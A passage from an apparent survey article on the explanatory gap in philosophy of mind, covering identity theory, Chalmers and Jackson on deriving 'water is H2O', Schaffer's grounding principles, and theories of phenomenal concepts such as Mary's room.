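The conclusion also leaves open which brain process pain is. In humans it would be something on the causal path from the toe to the swearing. The swearing of Levine's hydraulic visitors would have a physical cause too, but the argument does not settle whether that cause is a pain. The argument also does not distinguish experiences from other physical processes, so someone could accept every premise without learning why some of these processes hurt and others do not.

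## Whether an identity between brain and experience needs explaining

Suppose that the causal argument succeeds and neuroscientists find which brain process pain is, again called C-fibre firing here. Somebody may still ask why C-fibre firing comes with pain. An identity theorist, meaning a physicalist who thinks that experiences are brain processes, can reply that the question has no answer, because pain and C-fibre firing are the same thing and a thing cannot accompany itself. This is probably the strongest argument that there is no hard problem without a metaphysical gap. It does not depend on predictions about neuroscience, and it allows that people feel pain.

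### Two names for one planet

The ancient Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and both are Venus. Suppose an astronomer believes they are two planets, plots the path of each, and asks why the paths always coincide. If there were two planets, this would need explaining, since some force would have to hold them together while letting them occupy the same place. Once the astronomer learns that there is only one planet, there is no need to look for such a force.

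Once we know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, we don't need to explain why they are always in the same place. We can still ask why Venus shines in the evening for some months and in the morning for others (its orbit lies inside ours, so we see it first on one side of the sun and then on the other), why people took it for two bodies, and what convinced astronomers that it was one.

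People often state the hard problem as a contrast, asking why C-fibre firing feels like pain rather than like a tickle, or like nothing. We normally answer such a question by saying what made the difference between what happened and something else that could have happened. For example, a kettle boiled at 95 degrees rather than 100 because the kitchen is about 1,500 metres up a mountain, and at sea level it would have boiled at 100. If pain is C-fibre firing, then by Kripke's argument about rigid designators no possible situation contains one without the other. C-fibre firing could then never have felt like a tickle, so nothing had to prevent it from doing so.

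Papineau, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, concludes that identities in general need no explanation because they could not have been otherwise. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, or why nobody mentioned it before, but not why Twain was Clemens.

The appeal to necessity is weak, because people do explain truths that could not have been otherwise. For example, adding up consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9), because enlarging a square of dots by one row and one column always takes the next odd number of dots. So a "rather than" question may need only an alternative that we have not yet ruled out by reasoning, and C-fibres firing without pain seems to be such an alternative. Papineau has a stronger argument when he says that an identity involves only one thing, so there is no connection to explain.

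### What identity theorists refuse to explain

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, replies to those who ask how the brain "gives rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke, he remarks, but H2O does not give rise to water, and the books on his shelves do not give rise to his library.

In McLaughlin and Sobrado's *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026), Brian McLaughlin supposes that neuroscientists find that people have a certain type of experience, E, exactly when their brains are in a certain type of state, N. If E is N, it is wrong-headed to ask why N gives rise to E and not to some other experience, because that question assumes that E and N are two things. We can still ask why people have E if and only if their brains are in N, and McLaughlin thinks this question "cries out for an answer". His answer is that E is N. The identity explains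 the correlation, just as the identity of Hesperus with Phosphorus explains why their paths coincide. He does not think the identity itself has an explanation.

McLaughlin adds that an identity lets us reuse explanations we already have. If N makes people wince, and pain is N, we know why pain makes people wince. He credits this point to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who defended it in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999) and also hold that identities have no explanations. McLaughlin still thinks there is a hard problem, but he thinks physicalists can solve it with an identity.

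Rovelli says we need not explain why red looks red, any more than why the animal we call a cat looks like a cat. In his view "red", as the name of an experience, stands for the process we generally undergo when we see or remember the colour. The question about the cat sounds empty because it uses the same word twice. A child who asks why cats look the way they do can get a good answer about bones, fur and light. Asking why a particular pattern of activity in the visual cortex is an experience of red does not sound empty either, because it describes the process in two different ways. If Rovelli is right that both descriptions fit one process, there is no link between two processes to explain, but the comparison with the cat does not help show that he is right.

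Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, answers Chalmers by imagining two people. A "water-mysterian" accepts everything chemists say about water but still wants to know why water is H2O. A "life-mysterian" accepts the biology but still finds the aliveness of living things unexplained. Her only reply to either is that they should change their concepts, and she would say the same to people who cannot see how consciousness could be a brain process. She admits that the water-mysterian seems sillier partly because we know so much chemistry, and that a theory of consciousness may become more satisfying once we know as much about the brain. She doubts that this would convert the sceptics, because she thinks people design explanations for an audience that shares their rules, and the sceptics do not accept those rules.

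Hardcastle denies that the identity is a brute fact. The brute facts we accept, such as the existence of gravity, are few and basic, and she thinks it would be perverse to add one about a particular kind of biological tissue. Her position seems awkward, because an identity that is not brute ought to follow from something, and she does not say what.

### The reply that an identity has to be earned

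Chalmers replied in 1997 that Hardcastle's comparison gets the direction of explanation wrong. Her water-mysterian asks why water could not have been made of something else, a question chemists do not need to answer. They start from the molecules and show that a large collection of them would behave like water, which is a good explanation even if some other compound would have behaved the same way. The person puzzled about consciousness likewise starts from the nerve cells and asks why they are enough for pain.

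He also points out that geneticists, who knew from the meaning of the word what a gene has to do, never needed a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis". His slogan is "No identification without explanation", meaning that to justify an identity, one must show that one thing has what it takes to count as the other. Identity theorists about pain take the identity as a starting point, and he thinks only fundamental laws have this status elsewhere in nature. He says these theorists get all the explanatory benefit of a law without admitting that they have added anything to their picture of the world.

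The identity theorists of the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, tried to justify the identity between brain and experience. They proposed that to have an orange sensation is, roughly, to be in the sort of state that orange things cause. If that is what "having an orange sensation" means, scientists only have to find out which state orange things cause. Chalmers thinks this analysis leaves out how orange looks, but he credits Place and Smart with seeing that they needed an analysis.

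### Why water boils at 100 degrees

The disagreement is easier to follow in an ordinary scientific explanation. A chemist might explain why water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level like this:

1. The molecules in liquid H2O attract one another, so only the fastest escape into the air as vapour.
2. As the liquid warms up, more of the molecules move fast enough to escape, and the vapour pushes harder against its surroundings.
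3. At 100 degrees the vapour pushes as hard as the air does at sea level. The air pressing down on the liquid can no longer crush a bubble of vapour inside it, so bubbles grow throughout the liquid.
4. So H2O boils at 100 degrees at sea level.
5. Water is H2O.
6. So water boils at 100 degrees at sea level.

(The number 100 is not a discovery, because the people who devised the scale fixed it by the boiling point of water. The chemist explains why water boils at this temperature and not at a higher or lower one.)

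Steps 1 to 4 are entirely about H2O, so the chemist needs step 5 to reach a conclusion about water. Chemists learned step 5 by experiment, and one might think that they simply add it to the physics as a further premise. A neuroscientist could then explain pain in the same way:

1. Damage to a toe sets off C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing makes the person pull the foot away.
2. Pain is C-fibre firing.
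3. So damage to a toe causes pain, and pain makes the person pull the foot away.

Block and Stalnaker hold, roughly, that if the explanation of boiling leaves nothing out, it is hard to see what the explanation of pain leaves out.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that the chemist need not assume step 5 because anyone with enough information could derive it:

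1. H2O is the clear liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps around here.
2. The clear liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps around here is water.
3. So water is H2O.

The first line comes from the physical facts, with some additions that matter. People know the second simply by having the concept of water. So someone who had never heard of the discovery could make it by reasoning from the facts about the molecules. Similar steps would also show that what happens in the kettle counts as boiling.

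To derive the identity of pain with C-fibre firing in this way, we would need to know from the concept of pain alone that whatever state is caused by damage and makes us pull away is pain. A priori physicalists say that we do know something like this. Papineau and McLaughlin say that we do not, because we think of pain in terms of how it feels, not its causal role. They therefore have to assume the identity without deriving it. Their explanation of pain resembles the chemist's explanation of water only if the chemist also cannot derive the identity of water with H2O.

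### Whether the derivation works

Block and Stalnaker deny that anyone could work out from the physical facts, by reasoning alone, that water is H2O or that it boils at 100 degrees. Many philosophers doubt that "water" has a definition, and any definition like "the clear liquid in the lakes" has a problem if the lakes turn out to contain two clear liquids.

Chalmers and Jackson agree that there may be no such definition, but they don't think the derivation needs one. Suppose that Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he had good reason for it, yet most people judge that he did not know it. They can judge this without a definition of knowledge, and four decades of attempts had produced none that most philosophers accepted.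 Similarly, without a definition of water, we would probably say that there were two kinds of water if the lakes contained roughly equal amounts of two clear liquids.

They also think we need more than the physical facts to start with. They add

- a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other facts require;
- a "you are here" marker, which tells the reasoner who and when they are;
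- a complete account of what everyone experiences.

The first two additions let Chalmers and Jackson answer two of Block and Stalnaker's examples. In one, a woman does not know that water consists of molecules. Even with a complete theory of physics and a description of the molecules in a boiling pot, she could not conclude that water was boiling, because for all she knew the liquid around her was something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she only needs to know where she is in the world the theory describes. The other example is "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does, so that there are two sorts of heat. The physical facts exclude it only once we add that there is nothing more. Block and Stalnaker object that this addition is not part of physics. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but point out that physicalism needs it too.

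Block and Stalnaker also imagine people on a planet whose lakes contain XYZ. These people could truly say that if there were any H2O and it behaved like that, it would not be boiling, because their word "boil" stands for a different process. Their claim is about what would be true in an imaginary situation, so it corresponds to the secondary reading of "water is not H2O". Chalmers and Jackson ask what people could work out about their own situation, which concerns the primary reading.

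A better objection from Block and Stalnaker is that armchair reasoning may draw on observation without our noticing. When we decide what to call water in an imagined case, we rely on theories and habits of thought picked up from science, such as a preference for simple accounts.

Chalmers and Jackson test this with the belief that the world is simple. If we can also say what would count as water in a world that is far from simple, then that belief cannot be what justifies our judgement, because it would be false there. If we can judge only simple worlds, then a full description already tells us that the world is simple, so we don't have to assume it beforehand. This seems a good reply for any one background belief, but it assumes that a full description would give us a definite answer, and they concede that it sometimes would not. When people found that "jade" covered two different minerals,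 they might have had to decide how to use the word, although Chalmers and Jackson think the decision to recognise two sorts of jade probably drew on what the word already meant.

The third addition is more of a concession. We recognise water partly by how it looks and tastes, and heat partly by how it feels, so Chalmers and Jackson claim to derive facts about water from physics alone only if the facts about experience also follow from physics. Papineau notes that Levine had pressed this point against them. The point weakens the claim that water is completely explained, but it does not remove the contrast with pain. The other facts about water seem to follow from the facts about physics and experience together, so if experience does not follow from physics, it is the only thing we have to add.

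Even if Block and Stalnaker are right that the derivation relies on background knowledge at some point, water and pain would still differ in an important way. As Yetter-Chappell observes, someone who knew all the microphysical facts could no longer imagine that water was not H2O, but apparently could still imagine zombies. Background knowledge from science does not seem to prevent this, since plenty of scientists can imagine zombies.

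Papineau replies that we cannot derive identities involving names from the physical facts, because names do not describe anything, yet nobody finds these identities mysterious. Chalmers and Jackson disagree about names. They imagine someone who accepts that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, published it as "Mark Twain" and is the person we are talking about when we use that name, but insists that Mark Twain never existed. This person knows all the relevant facts and is merely refusing to use a name. By contrast, someone who accepts everything about a friend's C-fibres but wonders whether the friend is in pain seems to be wondering about a fact.

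### Levine's two kinds of identity

In his later work, Levine distinguishes gappy identities, which leave an intelligible question about why they hold, from non-gappy ones, which do not. His argument does not depend on whether "water is H2O" can be deduced from the physical facts. He allows that there is no contradiction in the idea of a world with all our physical facts and no water. But the idea becomes contradictory once we add that water is H2O, and nobody feels that this added statement needs an explanation. To rule out a world of zombies, we have to add that pain is C-fibre firing, or something like it, and people do ask why that is so.

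Levine's position is more modest than Chalmers's and therefore harder to attack through the example of water. But Levine uses the distinction between gappy and non-gappy identities to separate zombies from worlds without water, so he can't use the conceivability of zombies as independent evidence that the identity of pain is gappy. Kostić, in *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation*, concludes that Levine establishes only a gap in our knowledge. To show that nobody can intelligibly explain the identity, Levine would need a separate argument that explanations can be intelligible only on conceptual grounds.

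Papineau thinks the question "why is pain C-fibre firing?" seems intelligible only because we do not really believe that pain is C-fibre firing. If we believed it as firmly as we believe that water is H2O, we would stop asking. He reports that Levine, by the time of his book *Purple Haze*, had come to agree that the puzzlement comes from an intuitive dualism. Papineau's diagnosis may be true, but it is hard to test, because he can say of any physicalist who remains puzzled that they haven't fully accepted physicalism.

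### What a derivation would explain

Papineau asks what we would gain if we could derive the identity of pain with C-fibre firing, and finds the question surprisingly hard to answer.

If identities have no explanations, we might still explain why anyone should believe that experiences are identical to brain states. Jackson says that physicalists would have no reason to believe this without such an explanation. Papineau answers that we can get the evidence by observation. For example, water and H2O both expand on freezing, which is good evidence that water is H2O. It makes no difference that people learned this about water by looking at ice rather than by thinking about the word "water".

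We might be explaining why C-fibre firing amounts to pain, if pain is a broader state that creatures without C-fibres could also be in. To explain this, we need to know what the broader state is, but we could have discovered that too. Or we might be explaining what pain does. But if pain is C-fibre firing, we can already explain why pain makes people pull their feet away, however we discovered the identity.

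Chalmers and Jackson would say that Papineau has overlooked how much we have to assume. We can derive "water is H2O" from the facts we start with, so we explain water without assuming anything more. When we assume that pain is C-fibre firing, we assume the identity as well as the physics. They accept that an identity does not add a new thing to the world, as a law connecting two things would. But identity theorists infer their identity from correlations, use it to explain those correlations and don't explain it further, which is how dualists treat their laws. Chalmers and Jackson also distinguish between a fact that rests on nothing more basic in the world and a fact that cannot be derived. Water and H2O are one thing, but we can still explain that H2O counts as water because it fills the lakes and so on, and the corresponding question is what makes C-fibre firing count as pain.

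An identity theorist will probably say that nothing makes a brain state count as pain, except that it is what we think of when we think about how pain feels. This may be true, but no one says the same about water. So Chalmers seems right that the identity would be unlike familiar ones, at least for minds that are not wired like the creature Yetter-Chappell imagines. The number of such identities also matters. Chalmers hopes that brute identities would at least be simple, but the list would be very long if every shade, smell and itch needed its own, with no pattern connecting them.

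But he goes too far when he suggests that identity theorists are only calling a law by another name. If pain is C-fibre firing, it has all the effects of C-fibre firing, whereas a dualist who connects the two by a law still has to find a causal role for pain. McLaughlin therefore thinks fundamental laws linking brain and experience are wildly implausible. The two views may leave the same number of things unexplained, but they give different explanations of behaviour, such as swearing after stubbing a toe.

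### What it is still fair to ask

If pain is C-fibre firing, the identity theorist does not have to explain why the two go together or what stops C-fibre firing from feeling like a tickle. Nobody could answer these questions, so leaving them unanswered is not a failure of neuroscience. But this reply works only if the identity is true. McLaughlin calls the question "wrong-headed if the identity theory is true", and then asks whether the theory is true.

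It is therefore fair to ask why we should believe it. Discovering that E and N always occur together would not be enough, because the correlation fits several views. McLaughlin lists six explanations of it:

- N causes E;
- N constitutes E, roughly as a lump of clay constitutes a statue;
- N realizes E, as the chemical structure of salt realizes its solubility;
- E emerges from N, by a basic law of nature;
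- E is a more general property of which N is a specific form, as red is of scarlet;
- N is E.

He thinks that if neuroscientists found strict correlations between brain states and experiences, identity would be the best explanation overall. They have not found them yet, and he says his view faces formidable challenges, though he expects to meet them. Most are philosophical, including whether zombies are possible if we can coherently conceive of them. The case for an identity over a law depends largely on simplicity and the causal argument, since the same brain scans would support either. Chalmers and Jackson suggest a stricter test, on which scientists who have no reason to think they could in principle derive an identity are entitled to believe only in a correlation. If that test is right, physicalists who accept a conceptual gap cannot justify the identity. But it seems too strict, because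 it would make it unreasonable to accept an identity as the best explanation of the correlation, however good that explanation was.

Physicalists should also explain why a brain process and a pain seem so different, even to people convinced that they are the same. Astronomers can give a similar explanation for why Venus looked like two planets: people never saw it in the evening and morning skies at once and had no reason to connect the two.

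## Whether ordinary scientific explanations leave the same gap

Chalmers and his critics disagree about whether anyone could deduce facts about water from facts about H2O, but both sides take the H2O molecules for granted. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, starts with two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, and argues that nobody could work out by reasoning alone that they make up a molecule. If he is right, the explanations that Levine and Chalmers treat as models also contain gaps, and the gap between brain and experience is not special.

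Schaffer is a physicalist but not an identity theorist. He claims that some physical state grounds pain, not that pain is identical to that state. C-fibre firing can again stand for the physical state.

### What grounding is

One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, Beijing has over 14 million inhabitants in virtue of facts about where people live, how they act and what their attitudes are, as deRosset points out in *Grounding Explanations* (2013). These facts are what having that population amounts to, not causes of it, as a rise in the birth rate might be. Philosophers who use the notion of grounding commonly treat it as basic and explain it through examples, according to the Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018).

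Schaffer compares grounding with causation and logic. When a rock breaks a window, laws of nature link the cause to the effect. In a proof, rules of inference link the premises to the conclusion. He thinks grounding also needs a link, which he calls a grounding principle.

In *Transparency and the Explanatory Gap* (2021), Trogdon calls an explanation transparent if it makes clear why the thing explained should be true, given what explains it. Schaffer holds that there is an explanatory gap wherever this clarity is missing and we cannot see why a basic fact should bring with it this further fact rather than a different one or none.

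### From atoms to a molecule

Mereological nihilists think that things never combine to make a further thing. Where most people would count three atoms and a molecule, a nihilist counts only three atoms bonded together. Universalists hold that any things at all make up a further thing, so there is an object consisting of the Eiffel Tower and your left shoe. Both views are odd, but neither contradicts itself. So someone who knew everything about the three atoms and reasoned perfectly would still need a principle of composition to conclude that there was a molecule.

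Knowing the definition of a molecule would not help, because a definition specifies what something must be like to count as a molecule, not whether any such thing exists. Looking more closely would not help either. Chalmers imagines a perfect reasoner watching a kind of film of the whole world that shows every particle. Schaffer replies that the film would look the same whether or not the atoms made up a molecule. He suspects this is why we infer wholes from their parts without noticing that we have made an assumption.

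Even if the atoms do make up something, we need a further principle to work out its properties. Rounded off, a hydrogen atom has a mass of 1 unit and an oxygen atom a mass of 16. Schaffer's calculation then runs:

1. The three atoms have masses of 1, 1 and 16.
2. The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.
3. So the molecule has a mass of 18.

If masses multiplied, the answer would be 16. Schaffer also describes zeroism, the view that composite objects exist but have no mass, location or effects, which would make the answer 0. He cannot guess why anyone would believe in such objects, but he finds no contradiction in them. Even the familiar rule of adding masses is only approximately true, because in special relativity the mass of a whole is not simply the sum of the masses of its parts.

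### A principle for pain

If chemists rely on principles that nobody can establish by reasoning alone, Schaffer sees no objection to the same sort of principles linking brains with experiences. In his deliberately simple example, a person has three C-fibres, each of which can fire with an intensity from 0 to 5.

1. The three C-fibres fire with intensities of 1, 1 and 5.
2. The painfulness of an experience is the sum of these intensities.
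3. So the person has a pain of 7 on a scale from 0 to 15.

A principle that picked out the highest intensity would give 5, and one that always gave 0 would describe a zombie. As with mass, we cannot tell from the first line which principle holds. Schaffer leaves it to scientists and philosophers to find the actual principles.

He also describes a "dead world" as a counterpart to the zombie world. It matches ours particle for particle, but the particles never make up anything larger, so it contains no living things. He argues that if conceiving of zombies refuted physicalism about experience, conceiving of a dead world would refute physicalism about biology, and few people think biology threatens physicalism. In his view, we can conceive of both worlds, but neither is possible, because the principles that actually hold rule them out.

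Schaffer does not expect everyone to find such principles satisfying. He recalls that Newton could not explain why masses attract one another, at a time when people thought a good explanation had to involve one thing pushing another. Later physicists came to accept gravitational force as basic and used it to explain other things. This history supports Schaffer's claim that we can get used to a new kind of explanation, but a physicalist does not want to accept experience as basic, the way physicists accepted gravity.

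### The gap that remains

Schaffer seems right that principles of composition are not truths of logic, but it is less clear that they have much to do with the hard problem. Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, uses the example of a koala. Perhaps nobody could deduce from the facts about particles that there are koalas, since nobody could rule out nihilism, the view that particles never make up larger things. But someone who knew all those facts could deduce that there were "particles arranged koala-wise", meaning arranged as they would be if they made up a koala. Rabin thinks that the same facts would not reveal whether any particles were arranged "consciousness-wise". So we can still conceive of a physical duplicate of our world without experience, but not of one in which nothing is arranged like a koala.

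The difference seems to be whether knowing what a thing is tells us which arrangement of particles to look for. Anyone who knows what a koala is knows to look for a stout, furry arrangement that climbs trees and eats eucalyptus leaves. Someone who has stubbed a toe knows what pain is, but this gives them no idea which arrangement to look for. An a priori physicalist would disagree and tell them to look for whatever performs the function of pain. Schaffer cannot give that answer, because he accepts that zombies are conceivable.

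Elisabetta Sassarini's *No Ground to Bridge the Gap* (2021), a paper in the journal *Synthese* that is also available on the PhilArchive website, develops Rabin's objection. Sassarini, of the University of Bologna, grants for the sake of argument that there are gaps between atoms and molecules and that grounding principles bridge them. She argues that a different gap remains for experience. Her argument compares three situations in each case:

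| | Atoms and molecules | Brain and pain |
|---|---|---|
| Not even an appearance of the further thing | The atoms do not bond | C-fibres fire and nothing hurts |
| The appearance, but no further thing | The atoms bond but make up nothing else | C-fibre firing hurts, but there is no special property of painfulness |
| The further thing as well | The atoms make up a molecule | There is a special property of painfulness |

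We can use Schaffer's principles to tell whether we are in the second situation or the third. His dead world is an example of the second, because its particles behave exactly as ours do and we could go on talking as if it contained koalas. A zombie world is an example of the first. Chemistry rules out the first situation for water by explaining how atoms bond, but Sassarini argues that neuroscience has not ruled it out for pain. She concludes that Schaffer is wrong to treat the two worlds alike and needs another argument that zombies are impossible.

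This objection seems to me correct as far as explanation goes, and Schaffer concedes part of what it relies on. He says that we find it harder to overlook the difference between a world with experience and one without, perhaps because we know our own experience so intimately. He also thinks that nobody can know for certain that nihilism is false. But a person with a stubbed toe knows that it hurts, so they have something to explain whichever view of composition is right.

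Schaffer could say that people who have felt pain do not know everything about what pain is. On one version of his view, part of what it is to be a pain is to depend on a certain brain state, which we can discover only by investigation. The philosopher Gideon Rosen would object that we can know what pain is without knowing what it depends on in the brain. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, replies on the view's behalf that people also knew what water was, in an everyday sense, before they knew about H2O. That is a fair answer to Rosen, but it leaves open Levine's question of why C-fibre firing hurts, so the link between the brain state and the pain is still not transparent.

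In a shorter reply, Chalmers denies that there is any deep question about whether atoms make up a molecule. If the word "molecule" is merely a convenient way to talk about bonded atoms, no principle is missing. Schaffer answers that we should then treat experience the same way. If the meanings of words can guarantee that certain atoms make up a liquid that mixes with others, they can also guarantee that certain neurons make up somebody miserable. But although we can choose how to talk about bonded atoms without leaving anything out, we cannot settle whether somebody is miserable by choosing how to talk about neurons.

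### A grounding principle or a law of nature

The principle that adds up the firing of C-fibres looks like something a neuroscientist might infer from many measurements. Sassarini points out that a dualist could accept it as a law of nature. Pautz supposes that Chalmers and Schaffer accept the same brain scans and agree that experiences are distinct from brain states. Chalmers says that a certain firing rate produces a certain intensity of pain by a law of nature, and Schaffer says that the firing rate grounds the pain. They could use the same equation, and both would have to discover it by observation. Pautz invents a word for each link, so that brain states "bling" pains according to Chalmers and "zing" them according to Schaffer, and remarks that the disagreement no longer sounds very profound.

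The official difference is that a grounding principle holds in every possible world, while a law of nature holds in ours but might not have. Zombies are therefore possible on Chalmers's view but not on Schaffer's. But Schaffer counts a world as possible only if it has the same grounding principles as ours, which is why his principle about pain holds in all possible worlds. He accepts that a zombie world is logically possible, so he agrees with Chalmers that the idea is coherent.

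Rabin objects that a dualist could use the same strategy. He imagines a "wolf physicalist" who counts a world as possible only if it shares our laws of nature as well. Zombies would then be impossible even if Chalmers's theory were true, but nobody would call that theory physicalism. Rabin suspects that what Schaffer calls logical possibility is what everybody else in this debate means by possibility, which would make Schaffer a dualist by the usual standards. To avoid this, Schaffer needs a reason to think that his set of worlds is the relevant one for deciding whether physicalism is true.

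Schaffer responds to the charge that he needs something extra to get from the physical facts to experience. He thinks the physical facts are enough for experience in the way that premises are enough for a conclusion, even though we also need rules of inference. In Kripke's story, God would need to create only the physical world, provided that the grounding principles were already in place. Without any principles, God would have to create everything separately, including molecules and koalas. This explains why needing a principle does not make experience exceptional, but it does not distinguish Schaffer from Chalmers, who can also say that God would need to create only the physical world, provided that the laws linking brains and experiences were in place.

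In another paper, *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, Schaffer offers a better reason to distinguish the two views. Schaffer argues that the physical states that go with experiences are not fundamental, so no fundamental law can link them with experiences. Brain states are large, complicated arrangements of particles, and basic laws of physics are not about such things. Grounding principles are not restricted in this way, because they connect different levels of nature. Pautz replies that there could be basic laws about complicated things. For example, it might have been a basic law, though an unlikely one, that any system vanishes when it reaches a certain degree of organisation. If Pautz is right, Schaffer has shown only that Chalmers's laws would be unusual.

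The no-gap reply is right that there is no metaphysical gap if the link between brain and experience is a grounding principle in some robust sense, but wrong about this if the link is a law of nature. A physicalist who relies on grounding, however, loses much of what makes physicalism attractive. An identity theorist can hope that the fundamental laws are simple enough to print on a T-shirt, which Chalmers says is what physicists want. Pautz argues that a grounding theorist needs as many extra principles linking brains with experiences as a dualist needs laws.

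Schaffer answers that only fundamental things count against a theory's simplicity, so grounded experiences do not. Pautz tests this against a theory on which the first state of the universe grounds every later state. If Schaffer were right, this theory would be much simpler than ordinary physics, because no later state would count against its simplicity, yet it needs just as many equations.

Schaffer can also argue that his picture of nature is more uniform, since grounding connects every level to the one below, while Chalmers's laws apply only to things like brains. Pautz doubts that the picture would stay uniform in detail, because a few general principles might be enough for molecules and mountains, while pains, smells and colours would each need their own.

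Grounding does not seem to help with the causal argument either. Pautz thinks that it does no better than dualism at explaining how a pain can make somebody swear. Kim aimed his principle at physicalists who, like Schaffer, deny that pains are brain states.

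## Whether our concepts of experience produce the gap

If experience leaves a gap that molecules and koalas do not, a physicalist has to explain what is special about it without making it something over and above the physical. Many a posteriori physicalists answer that the difference lies in how we think about experience. Someone who has been in pain has a concept of pain that works differently from any concept in neuroscience. That concept and a neuroscientific one may pick out the same brain process, but nobody could reason from one to the other. On this view the gap is between the concepts. Philosophers call a concept of an experience that we gain by having it a phenomenal concept, and Daniel Stoljar named this defence the phenomenal concept strategy.

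### Mary leaves the room

Supporters of the strategy usually begin with an example that Frank Jackson devised against physicalism in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and screens she has learned every physical fact about colour, including what happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself. Jackson's knowledge argument runs:

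1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a further fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about seeing red are not physical facts.

Mary has something of a real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, a colour-blind colour scientist. He discusses her case from the point of view of vision science in the collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge*, which also contains a reply to the knowledge argument by Jackson, who had become a physicalist.

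A priori physicalists reject the second step. Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He says that if her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once because she would know what blue things do to her nervous system. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, rather than information, much like someone learning to ride a bicycle. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers assumes that Mary learns a fact, but he points out that she might be coming to know an old fact in a new way.

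According to a posteriori physicalists, as Janet Levin explains in *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, Mary acquires new concepts of the same neural or functional properties that she had studied in her room under other descriptions. Suppose someone reads a long police file on a man known as Suspect 14 and later sits beside him on a train. The reader can now think "this man takes sugar in his tea". Studying the file could not have made that thought possible, even if the file records that Suspect 14 takes sugar. The thought is new, but it is about the same man and the same habit. Mary likewise could not think "this is what it is like to see red" until she had an experience for "this" to refer to.

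The comparison is weak because the reader recognises the man on the train by his face and voice, which are further facts about him. If Mary recognises a brain state by how it feels, the feeling looks like a further fact about the brain state, and the dualist can ask where it came from. A theory of phenomenal concepts therefore has to explain how someone can think of an experience directly, without relying on some other property of it.

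### Recognising, quoting and pointing

Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A walker in the desert who notices an unfamiliar kind of cactus may later be able to spot "another of those" without knowing its name or any botany. A botanist may have a scientific concept of the same kind, but the walker could not work out by thought alone that the two concepts refer to the same thing. The walker recognises the cactus by its look, but Loar held that we recognise a pain by the pain itself.

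Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, explain how such a concept would produce the gap. Even our concept of red is connected to other concepts, since we correct our judgements about red things when we learn that the lighting is odd. A phenomenal concept has no such connections to physical or functional concepts. So however much we learn about C-fibres, we can always think "all that might be true, and this feeling might still be absent". Explanations in neuroscience contain only physical and functional concepts, so they never seem to explain the feeling.

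Any such theory should explain how people can think about a pain they are not having. Loar's theory does this well, because an ability to recognise toothache persists between toothaches. It is less clear how a toothache can serve as its own means of recognition when there is no toothache. Chalmers objects that Loar takes for granted what most needs explaining, namely how a state of some neurons could present itself to a person so directly.

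Papineau and Katalin Balog have defended a different theory, on which a phenomenal concept works like quotation marks. We can mention the word "dog" by putting it in quotation marks. The concept of a pain has the form "the experience: ___", with a pain in the blank, or in Papineau's version perhaps an image of one. Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) contrasts this with the concept of water. A person can use any neurons to think about water, as long as those neurons have the right causal links to water. But a thought about one's present pain is about pain because it contains that pain. The thought doesn't describe the pain, so a reasoner has no description to match against physical facts about the brain. It also gives its thinker a vivid grasp of what the pain is like, which a thought about C-fibres does not.

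The quotation theory has more trouble with absent pains. A patient leaving the dentist may think, truly, "that pain has gone". Papineau considers the harder thought "I am not now having or imagining THAT experience". It seems that this thought could be true, but on the simplest version of the theory it never could be, because thinking it would mean filling the blank with the experience or an image of it. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau treats phenomenal concepts as perceptual concepts, which he explains as stored templates. A template can presumably stay stored while nobody is in pain. Balog says that only thoughts about one's own present experience contain the experience, and that thoughts about past pains, or other people's, depend on those thoughts.

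Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful for explaining the gap. Most people who find zombies conceivable are not in pain at the time. If their thoughts about pain contain no pain, its presence cannot directly explain why they find a gap. Balog could reply that a concept they first acquired by having pains still includes no physical description, so they still could not deduce from neuroscience that it applies.

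John Perry, Jenann Ismael and others compare phenomenal concepts with words such as "I", "here" and "now". A complete map of a city does not show lost visitors where they are unless it has a "you are here" marker, which adds no new street to the map. A complete account of the brain might similarly leave Mary unable to tell which of the states it describes is "this one". In Perry's version, as Yetter-Chappell describes it, the mind keeps general knowledge in files and its current perceptions in a separate temporary store. When Mary first sees red, the experience enters the temporary store. She cannot connect it with her file on red until she learns something more, such as that a tomato is causing it.

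This theory has the most trouble with pains a person isn't feeling now. "This state" can only refer to a present state. People can say "that state" about last month's toothache, but something has to single out the toothache from everything else that was happening in their heads then. The natural candidate is a memory of what it felt like, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

Chalmers also objects that the lost visitor's ignorance depends on the visitor's position, since other people who know all the facts about the city can say where the visitor is. But he argues that anyone, from any position, could know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for Mary to see red. Papineau once likened phenomenal concepts to demonstratives such as "this" and "that", but he has since rejected the comparison in *Phenomenal Concepts Are Not Demonstrative*.

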